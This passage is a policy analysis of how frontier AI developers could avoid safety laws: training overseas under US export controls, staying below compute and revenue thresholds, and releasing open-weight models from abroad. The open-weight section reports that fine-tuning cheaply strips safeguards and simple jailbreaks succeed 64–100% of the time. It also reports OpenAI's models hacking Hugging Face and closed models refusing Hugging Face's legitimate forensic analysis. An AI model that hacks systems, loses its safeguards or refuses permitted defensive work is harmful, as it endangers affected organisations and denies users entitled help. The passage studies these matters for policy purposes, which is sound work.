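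Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied any diversion (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). AsiaOne reported on 13 November that Malaysia's trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had sent chips on to other countries (*Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it to get around American export controls.

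Whatever the investigators find, the Chinese companies were avoiding an export rule, so their behaviour is limited evidence of how developers would respond to an affirmative safety requirement. A company that cannot get enough chips at home has a strong reason to train abroad even at great expense, whereas a company facing a safety requirement can stay and comply. The Chinese case is good evidence that companies can separate a large training run from the staff who direct it, but poor evidence that they would do so to avoid writing a safety case.

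### Controls that follow the chips

The United States can regulate foreign data centres mainly because the chips in them depend on American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan, using American software and equipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or come from a plant that depends on it. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need an American licence.

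The most far-reaching plan to control computing abroad was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips, adversaries such as China almost none, and a large middle group of countries limited access. American cloud companies that wanted the easiest way to deploy chips in the middle group had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

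The rule's caps on chips abroad came closest to directly limiting the movement of training overseas, although their aim was to keep computing power under friendly control. They would have restricted a company's total foreign capacity much more than any single training run. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in one Gulf state, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. The rule would also have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries.

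The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The US government also still has some power over models, since it had used export controls against two Anthropic models in June.

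The November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as based where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the licence requirement still applies if a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary registered in Singapore.

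"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Training a model on that many chips would take about a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's threshold.

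The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below it by dividing a connected cluster between two buildings. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that frontier-scale data centres are too big to hide, but that unless regulators adopt countermeasures, developers could evade rules based on computing power by spreading training over many smaller sites.

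The rule also covers chips that are already abroad if somebody transfers them or changes their use. Data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nobody yet knows how many will apply, or what Washington can do to an operator that already has all the chips it needs, beyond blocking sales of the next generation. That is a serious threat because the industry replaces its hardware every few years.

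All this depends on knowing who the customer is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration left office. The November rule also puts pressure on suppliers. They need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but in export law that includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier can easily look up who owns Apex, but it will have more trouble with a newly registered company that hides its owner. Identity checks alone would also not show whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one.

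Location checks test whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could thus confirm that a chip was in Malaysia and not in Shanghai. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips, and Nvidia has developed optional software for them. Such checks could expose smuggling, but they don't prevent renting, because a rented chip stays at its declared location.

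Host countries may add their own controls. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Malaysia is considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips. It also quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who expects the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia. A host that fears losing its chip supply has a reason to cooperate with Washington that it would not have with Brussels, for example. The EU can bar a model from its market, but it has no comparable control over the chips used to train it.

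The US government has used its export controls to decide who gets computing power without considering whether the recipient's models are safe, though it could make supply conditional on safety too. For now, the controls hardly hinder American developers that want to train in Southeast Asia. The November rule requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States as long as the exporter reports the transaction. If Congress passed a safety requirement that applied only to training on American soil, an American lab could move its training run to Malaysia without needing one of those licences.

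## Staying below the size limits in the law

A developer can also avoid a frontier law without relocating by training a model slightly too small for it to cover. Frontier laws apply only above a compute threshold, and most of them impose their heavier duties only on companies above a certain revenue or level of spending. How easily a company can stay under these limits depends mostly on how the law counts compute, revenue and spending.

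### Why the laws use numbers

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take, but nobody knows how dangerous the model is until someone has built and tested it. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* why governments chose to regulate by training computation. For several years, larger training runs predictably produced more capable models. They also needed scarce chips and a lot of power, so regulators could see who was planning one. Only rich companies could afford them, which kept the burden of regulation away from small firms and ordinary users.

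As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text, in its training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations (FLOP). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at that number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American legislators have kept using the number.

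| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Money test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 FLOP | Large developer: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large developer: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

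New York's amended law uses the same two figures as California's, and Illinois modelled its law substantially on both, according to Latham & Watkins. Unlike the American thresholds, the EU's creates only a presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Under California law and the July FRONTIER Act, a developer above the compute threshold but below the financial one must still publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Developers above both thresholds must also publish a safety framework. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

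### Counting the computation

Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 FLOP for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of general text. The developer then uses another 3×10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which teach the model to follow instructions and work through hard problems.

8×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 1.1×10^26 FLOP

California's law and the July FRONTIER Act both count the original training run and any later training by the developer, so this model is 10% over the threshold, although neither stage would reach it alone. Under a law that counted only the original run, the model would be 20% under the threshold.

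The model crosses the threshold two-thirds of the way through the later training. If the developer released it before then and kept training it, the law could start to apply to it months after launch. California partly deals with this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used "or intends to use" enough computation. A developer that planned both stages is therefore covered from the beginning, although the state might need the developer's internal documents to prove the plan.

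The EU counts more computation toward its threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all computation used before deployment to improve a model's capabilities, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). The model in the example would exceed the EU's threshold anyway, since its pretraining alone uses eight times the limit.

### Who developed a modified model

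The answer is less clear if two companies divide the work. Company A does the pretraining with 8×10^25 FLOP, and Company B does the later training with 3×10^25. Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, the finished model probably counts as a frontier model in California, because the total includes the original training run. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. Neither company used that much, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer.

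That result makes sense if B is a start-up adapting a model it downloaded, but not if A and B belong to the same corporate group and split the work on purpose. California's law combines affiliates' revenue but has no equivalent rule for their computation. A court could still treat A and B as one developer, or decide that A had "initiated the training" of the finished model. The July FRONTIER Act is vaguer. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which could mean the entity's own computation or the total used to train the model.

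Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third as much computation as went into the original. Company B used 37.5% as much, so it would become a provider. It would not have become one if it had stopped at 2.6×10^25 FLOP, or 32.5%. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead compares its own computation with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk.

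The one-third rule is only guidance, and it is a poor measure of danger because someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The rule does prevent thousands of small companies from becoming providers each time they fine-tune a model for customer service, and the original provider keeps its own duties.

### Adding up a company's money

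The financial tests raise similar problems. The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act used a single test, $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text added spending as a measure and lengthened the period covered. The four hypothetical developers below have all trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

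| Revenue last calendar year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Large in California? | Large under the July FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $8 billion | No | No |
| $300 million | $400 million | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| $600 million | $1.2 billion | $700 million | Yes | No |
| $4 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | Yes | Yes, but not very large |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, credits the July bill with closing a gap for rich laboratories that sell nothing. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $32 billion with almost nothing on its website. Under the bill, such a laboratory would have duties from the day it crossed the compute threshold. But the heavier duties depend on both revenue and spending, so a laboratory without revenue would never face them, however much it spent. Transparency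 reports are due only when a developer deploys a model, so a laboratory that released nothing would only have to report incidents. The bill would close more of the gap if the heavier duties depended on either revenue or spending instead of both.

The measuring period affects fast-growing companies most. If a developer's revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it does not count as large in California until January 2028. A developer could also delay crossing the limit by a year by moving a big sale from December to January. The July FRONTIER Act would recalculate a rolling 36-month total on the first day of every month, so delaying a sale by a month would delay crossing the limit by about a month.

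Both texts combine the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. California includes control exercised "directly or indirectly", so the revenue of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder also controls DeepSeek, should count towards DeepSeek's total. All three parts of the federal definition in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives refer to control through an intermediary, so a literal reading would exclude a parent that owned a laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might well treat such a parent as an affiliate anyway. Neither text defines control, so it is uncertain whether a technology company with a 49% stake in a laboratory would count as an affiliate.

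California's revenue test has no geographical limit, so a foreign company's worldwide sales count. The July FRONTIER Act also counts all revenue, but it counts AI spending only if it is "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries. A laboratory in Hangzhou that pays Chinese engineers and rents Chinese servers is trading within China, so that spending probably would not count. Its payments to Nvidia or Amazon would count. If the laboratory spent $4 billion over three years, including $600 million with American suppliers, it could avoid the "large" category, while an American competitor with the same budget could not.

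An official could argue that all money spent building a product for American customers is spent in foreign commerce. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of "in commerce" makes that argument difficult. An American developer could try to benefit from the same wording by having a Malaysian subsidiary pay a Malaysian data centre, but the money it sent to the subsidiary would cross the American border.

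### Documented and possible avoidance

*Red Teaming AI Policy* sorts avoision of the EU AI Act into three categories and illustrates each with an older case. In each, companies or governments follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, and gain by doing so.

- **Scope:** The activity falls outside the law altogether. After the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified".
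- **Exemptions:** The activity fits an exception. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The AI Act has exemptions for research and for open-source models.
- **Categories:** The law applies, but in a lighter form. Chrysler designed a small 2001 car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, which faced less demanding environmental rules.

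A developer that trains a model just below the compute threshold in California's law falls outside the law's scope. Training just below the EU's threshold only moves the developer into a lighter category, because providers of smaller general-purpose models still have to document them.

When *Red Teaming AI Policy* appeared in 2025, little avoision of the AI Act had been documented, and the specific strategies the paper describes are mostly predictions. No developer is yet publicly known to have trained a model just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or to have split into smaller companies, to escape a safety law.

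The best-documented case of an AI product designed to stay below a legal limit is a chip. The October 2022 controls on exports to China covered powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly that speed, so the controls covered it. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip with the speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed test and restricted the A800 too. Nvidia had stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, a much stronger motive than avoiding a disclosure duty.

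*Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run. A proof requirement that could delay a release would give developers a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold, but whether they did would depend on how large a model they wanted. A developer that had planned a run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP could get under the American threshold by giving up about a tenth of its computation, and might hardly notice the loss. One that had planned 5×10^26 would have to give up four-fifths and would probably fall behind its competitors.

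The lack of known cases is weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding the thresholds, because such avoidance is hard to detect. A developer below California's threshold has nothing to file, and a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP might be that size because its developer ran out of money. The EU can more easily notice a suspicious cluster of models just under its limit, since it requires providers of smaller general-purpose models to record their training computation and show the record to the AI Office on request.

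### Whether computation still tracks danger

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take 2.5×10^25 in 2028 and less than 10^25 by 2030. That would put it below even the EU's threshold, though it would be no less dangerous.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", widens the gap. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 5×10^24 FLOP in total. A student with 100 billion parameters then trains on 12 trillion tokens, including those from the teacher, which takes another 7.2×10^24 FLOP. The EU would count both amounts, for a total of 1.22×10^25, just above its threshold. The American texts do not mention synthetic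 data, and without the compute used to generate it, the student is at about 7% of their threshold. Neither total would normally include the compute used to train the teacher, although much of the student's ability comes from that training. Students are usually weaker than their teachers but can still be stronger than the models that worried legislators a few years earlier.

Caputo's main concern is computation after training. "Reasoning" models do better when they spend longer on a question, and a user can also run a model many times and keep the best answer. Caputo argues that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training computation would have to be stretched quite far to cover this. The objection is weaker for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, since the American texts explicitly include it. But the computation customers use to run the finished model isn't counted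 toward the limits.

Caputo's case rested partly on reports from late 2024 that larger pretraining runs had begun to produce disappointing results. Other researchers disputed those reports at the time. Whoever was right, a legal threshold becomes less useful whenever developers can reach a dangerous capability below it, even if larger runs would produce something still more capable.

Thresholds can also cover too many companies, because more of them can afford a training run of any given size as chips improve. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that transparency was no longer enough. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would require independent testing of models above 10^25 FLOP and let the government block dangerous ones. In October the technology investor David Sacks objected that a bill Anthropic wrote with that threshold would "eventually sweep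 in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks's objection is a reason to raise a threshold over time, while efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. The right direction depends on the law's purpose. If legislators want early warning of capabilities that no model has had before, they need to watch the few companies with the largest training runs, and the threshold can rise with the frontier. If they want to control a particular capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that capability becomes cheaper to build. An affirmative safety requirement would probably have to serve both purposes, which a single threshold cannot do.

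### Repairing the limits

An anti-avoidance clause would deal with companies that split their work or their corporate structure to stay below a size limit. American merger law is a good model. Companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain size, and officials must disregard any device a company uses to avoid doing so. A similar clause would let a regulator add together the computation of Companies A and B if they had divided the training to stay outside the law. It would not apply to a developer that trained a smaller model, because the legislature chose not to regulate smaller models.

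A law can also cover models based on what they can do. The European Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would have no fixed compute threshold and would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would require developers to give the government access for testing but would not require approval to release a model.

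This is the best answer to efficiency gains and distillation, but it gives up the main advantage of a numerical threshold, because nobody knows whether the law applies until someone tests the model. A developer that would rather not know has little reason to test thoroughly. The words "could be modified" might also cover a very large number of open-weight models. A compute threshold that triggers testing automatically, combined with a power to designate smaller models, avoids most of these problems if the regulator has enough staff to look for those smaller models.

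Legislators can deal with distillation more directly. The version of New York's law passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such provision.

Spending is harder to shrink than the computation in a single run, because the total includes failed experiments and research staff. But in the July FRONTIER Act, spending matters only once a developer has passed 10^26 FLOP, so a developer that spent $10 billion on efficient models below that threshold would have no duties under the bill. The bill could cover such a company through its spending only if the spending test were an alternative to the compute threshold. The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer near $1 billion in spending could move itself into the more heavily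 regulated category by testing its models more carefully.

All these numbers need regular revision. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The July FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years and require the responsible official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. But the official could only raise the threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes letting the official lower it instead.

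## Open-weight models released from abroad

Even a well-drafted size limit is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that releases its model's weights. Governments can stop a hosted model much more easily. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June, the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

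Such an order would not work for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with published weights. If its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), closed its own service, downloaded copies would still work.

### What the developer can no longer do

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, filter answers, ban users, fix a safeguard that someone has defeated, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

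Gomes cites tests in which a few dozen training examples removed a model's safeguards within minutes. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China estimate that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Many attackers would not need to remove them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found something similar with Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. It refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

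Gomes objects that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the examples customers submit and close their accounts.

An affirmative safety requirement for an open-weight model therefore has to apply before the developer uploads the weights, and the evidence has to remain valid after other people modify the model. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after testers have tried to train it back in, and could not rely on filters or refusals.

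### From upload to business use

Moonshot, a Beijing company, offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own paid service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. After a release like this, several parties handle the model before it answers a customer's question, and some of them are within a foreign regulator's reach.

| Step | Who could have a duty | Possible duty | Main gap |
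|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The developer | Prove the model safe before publishing it | Only its home government can reliably stop it |
| Distribution | Hugging Face and similar platforms | Refuse large models that lack the required evidence | Foreign platforms and file-sharing networks |
| Modification | Companies that adapt the model | Retest it and accept liability for harm | Anonymous modifiers |
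| Hosting | Cloud companies | Offer only approved models | Foreign hosts and private servers |
| Business use | Firms that build the model into products | Record, disclose or replace it | Suppliers that hide or don't know its origin |
| Private use | The individual | Obey the criminal law on misuse | Hardly anyone would notice a violation |

Hugging Face, the largest of the distribution platforms, is an American company. It hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, but only a small number are near the frontier, so checking those against an official list would take little work. Finding modified copies under new names would take much more. Chinese developers can also use ModelScope, a platform run by Alibaba, and anyone can share models over file-sharing networks without a platform. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and within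 about a week somebody had leaked it through one of these networks.

People who modify a model mostly fall outside the AI Act, because removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the original training computation, the threshold for coverage. Gomes points instead to product liability, since the EU's revised directive makes companies liable for harm caused by a modified model they deploy. That gives a software firm a good reason to test what it sells, but it won't deter a criminal who posts an unrestricted version under a false name.

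Hosts are easier to regulate than the table might suggest, because the best open models are very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill 19 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Almost everybody who wants to run the model will therefore use a cloud company. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), which opposes export controls on models, also says that the firms that provide access are often the best placed to act.

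This advantage is temporary. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and at the same compression would fit in 160 gigabytes, which an expensive desktop computer can hold. In 2025, research listed on *Open-weight models*, a page from the AI-tracking group Epoch AI, found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

American businesses already make heavy use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, have used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These companies would obey a domestic rule, but complying could be difficult because a model can reach them inside another firm's product, and the House committees warn that replacing one can take months.

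Private misuse is the hardest part of the chain to police. The committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Even with its broad effects clause, South Korea's AI law has no practical way to stop someone who already has the model files.

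### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open models from some paperwork. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. A qualifying provider does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint an authorised representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

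None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk, whose provider has the same duties as if the model were closed. One of these duties is to protect the model from theft, which serves little purpose once the weights are public.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to train them. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token reaches the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP after training on about 33 trillion tokens. The leading open models could be on either side of that threshold. Most open models that people run at home are probably below it, as Gomes warns.

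Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it bars commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain separate permission. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements. A developer that adds such a term to earn money from its biggest users gives up the exemption.

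Uploading a model for free places it on the Union market if the upload is part of a commercial activity. Moonshot's release fits that description well, because the free weights serve as advertising for the company's paid hosted version. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed the hosted version's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Recital 103 says that putting a model in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from it. The release can still be a commercial activity, which is the Act's test for whether the provider is on the market. Charging for the model is a separate matter, and can disqualify the provider from the open-source exemption. A company can therefore place a free model on the market and still qualify for the lighter rules.

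The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a dangerous open model. Even a provider that complied could only delete its own files and ask the platforms to do the same.

### American limits on Chinese models

Americans can still legally download and run Chinese models. Most restrictions cover only governments' own use. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices, and several federal agencies barred it from theirs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the federal approach in October as a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors.

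Washington considered stronger measures during the year:

- In July, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were weighing procurement limits and security warnings. The Commerce Department had earlier looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later that week that sanctions were possible too.
- In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
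- In November, the administration was considering making companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to the Reuters story in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support.
- Two days after that story, the House committees published their recommendations, which include building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running.

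A January 2025 bill from Senator Hawley would go furthest, by forbidding imports of AI technology developed in China. Congress has not passed it.

The Entity List is a poor tool for stopping downloads because downloading a file sends nothing to the listed company. Z.ai is already on the list, yet Americans use its models freely. Treasury sanctions prohibit most dealings with their target, but the emergency-powers statute behind most of them exempts "information or informational materials". No court has decided whether that phrase covers model weights.

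#### Free speech

A ban on publishing or downloading weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights seem closer to the DVD program, because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read, although researchers study them and publish them to share results.

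The government would cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the TikTok law. That decision relied mainly on the risk that China could collect data on 170 million American users. A business that runs Kimi on its own servers sends no data to Moonshot, so the government would need a different justification. It might argue that the model could help attackers or contain hidden flaws. That argument would be stronger if the law applied the same test to American models.

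Requiring companies to disclose which model they use would be easier to defend, because courts are more tolerant of rules that make businesses state plain facts about their products.

#### Practical objections

Even people who worry about open-weight models have reasons to oppose a ban. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated after OpenAI's models hacked it in July. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and within hours had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, which would usually take days.

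Price also matters. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The House committees concluded that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo eleven days after their report.

Tech Policy Press published an argument for a middle course, in which governments ban no open models but require their developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels. This proposal is closer to an affirmative safety requirement than any measure aimed only at Chinese models. A ban based on nationality would give Chinese developers no reason to produce safety evidence, because no evidence could exempt them.

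### How far behind the open models are

Whether a foreign release undermines a domestic rule depends on how soon it comes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a general index of AI capability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out, because the gap widens by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

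Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), written for Epoch AI, bases that estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI had put the gap for GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Cyber skills can spread faster than general capabilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about six months behind overall but four in cybersecurity. The estimated gap also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimated a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train for tests they have seen.

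All these figures compare open models with closed models that customers can use. Laboratories finish their models some time before releasing them and may keep the strongest for themselves, so open models trail the best existing model by longer than these figures show, though nobody outside the companies knows how much longer.

### What a few months are worth

The table below covers a case in which a domestic law makes a developer hold back a model with a dangerous ability. It uses a gap of three months for general capability and six and a half months for hacking, and counts time from the day the developer would otherwise have released the model.

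| Length of the hold | General capability | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Ends 2 months before open models catch up | Ends 5.5 months before |
| 3 months | Ends as they catch up | Ends 3.5 months before |
| 6 months | Ends 3 months after | Ends half a month before |
| 12 months | Ends 9 months after | Ends 5.5 months after |

A 30-day review, like the voluntary American one, would end well before a comparable open model appeared. A year-long ban would keep a domestic product off the market even though, for much of that year, anyone could download a foreign equivalent with weaker safeguards.

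Defenders could have more time to prepare than the table shows. If the laboratory finished the model two months before its planned release, defenders with early access would have about eight and a half months before open models matched its hacking ability. Holding the model back might also slow foreign developers, because they cannot copy the outputs of a model they can't use. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. However, Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that such copying, known as distillation, could explain Kimi K3's performance.

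Some people conclude from the gap that domestic rules are futile. In June, Uren (2026) agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that governments could no longer confine offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. A rule that raised the price of American models could also push customers towards Chinese ones.

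The other conclusion is that the delay is useful in itself. The best example is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that started the debate. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months later, the release of GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. The vulnerability count comes from Anthropic, which chose the delay, and flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. In a test listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

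The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can fix thousands of flaws in six months, and those fixes remain in place after the open model is released. Six months is much less helpful against a model that can design a pathogen, because developing a vaccine or getting every DNA order screened takes longer. The argument that national requirements are futile is therefore strong once a foreign developer is willing to release such a model.

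Rules on training and internal use keep their value whatever foreign developers publish, because a less capable Chinese model on the internet does nothing to reduce the harm if a company loses control of its most advanced model. Rules for the newest models also keep their value, since those models are always some months ahead of the open ones. But open models reach the same abilities some months later, which is a good argument against long bans on abilities that have already spread and gives regulators a deadline for their reviews.

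### Restraint in China

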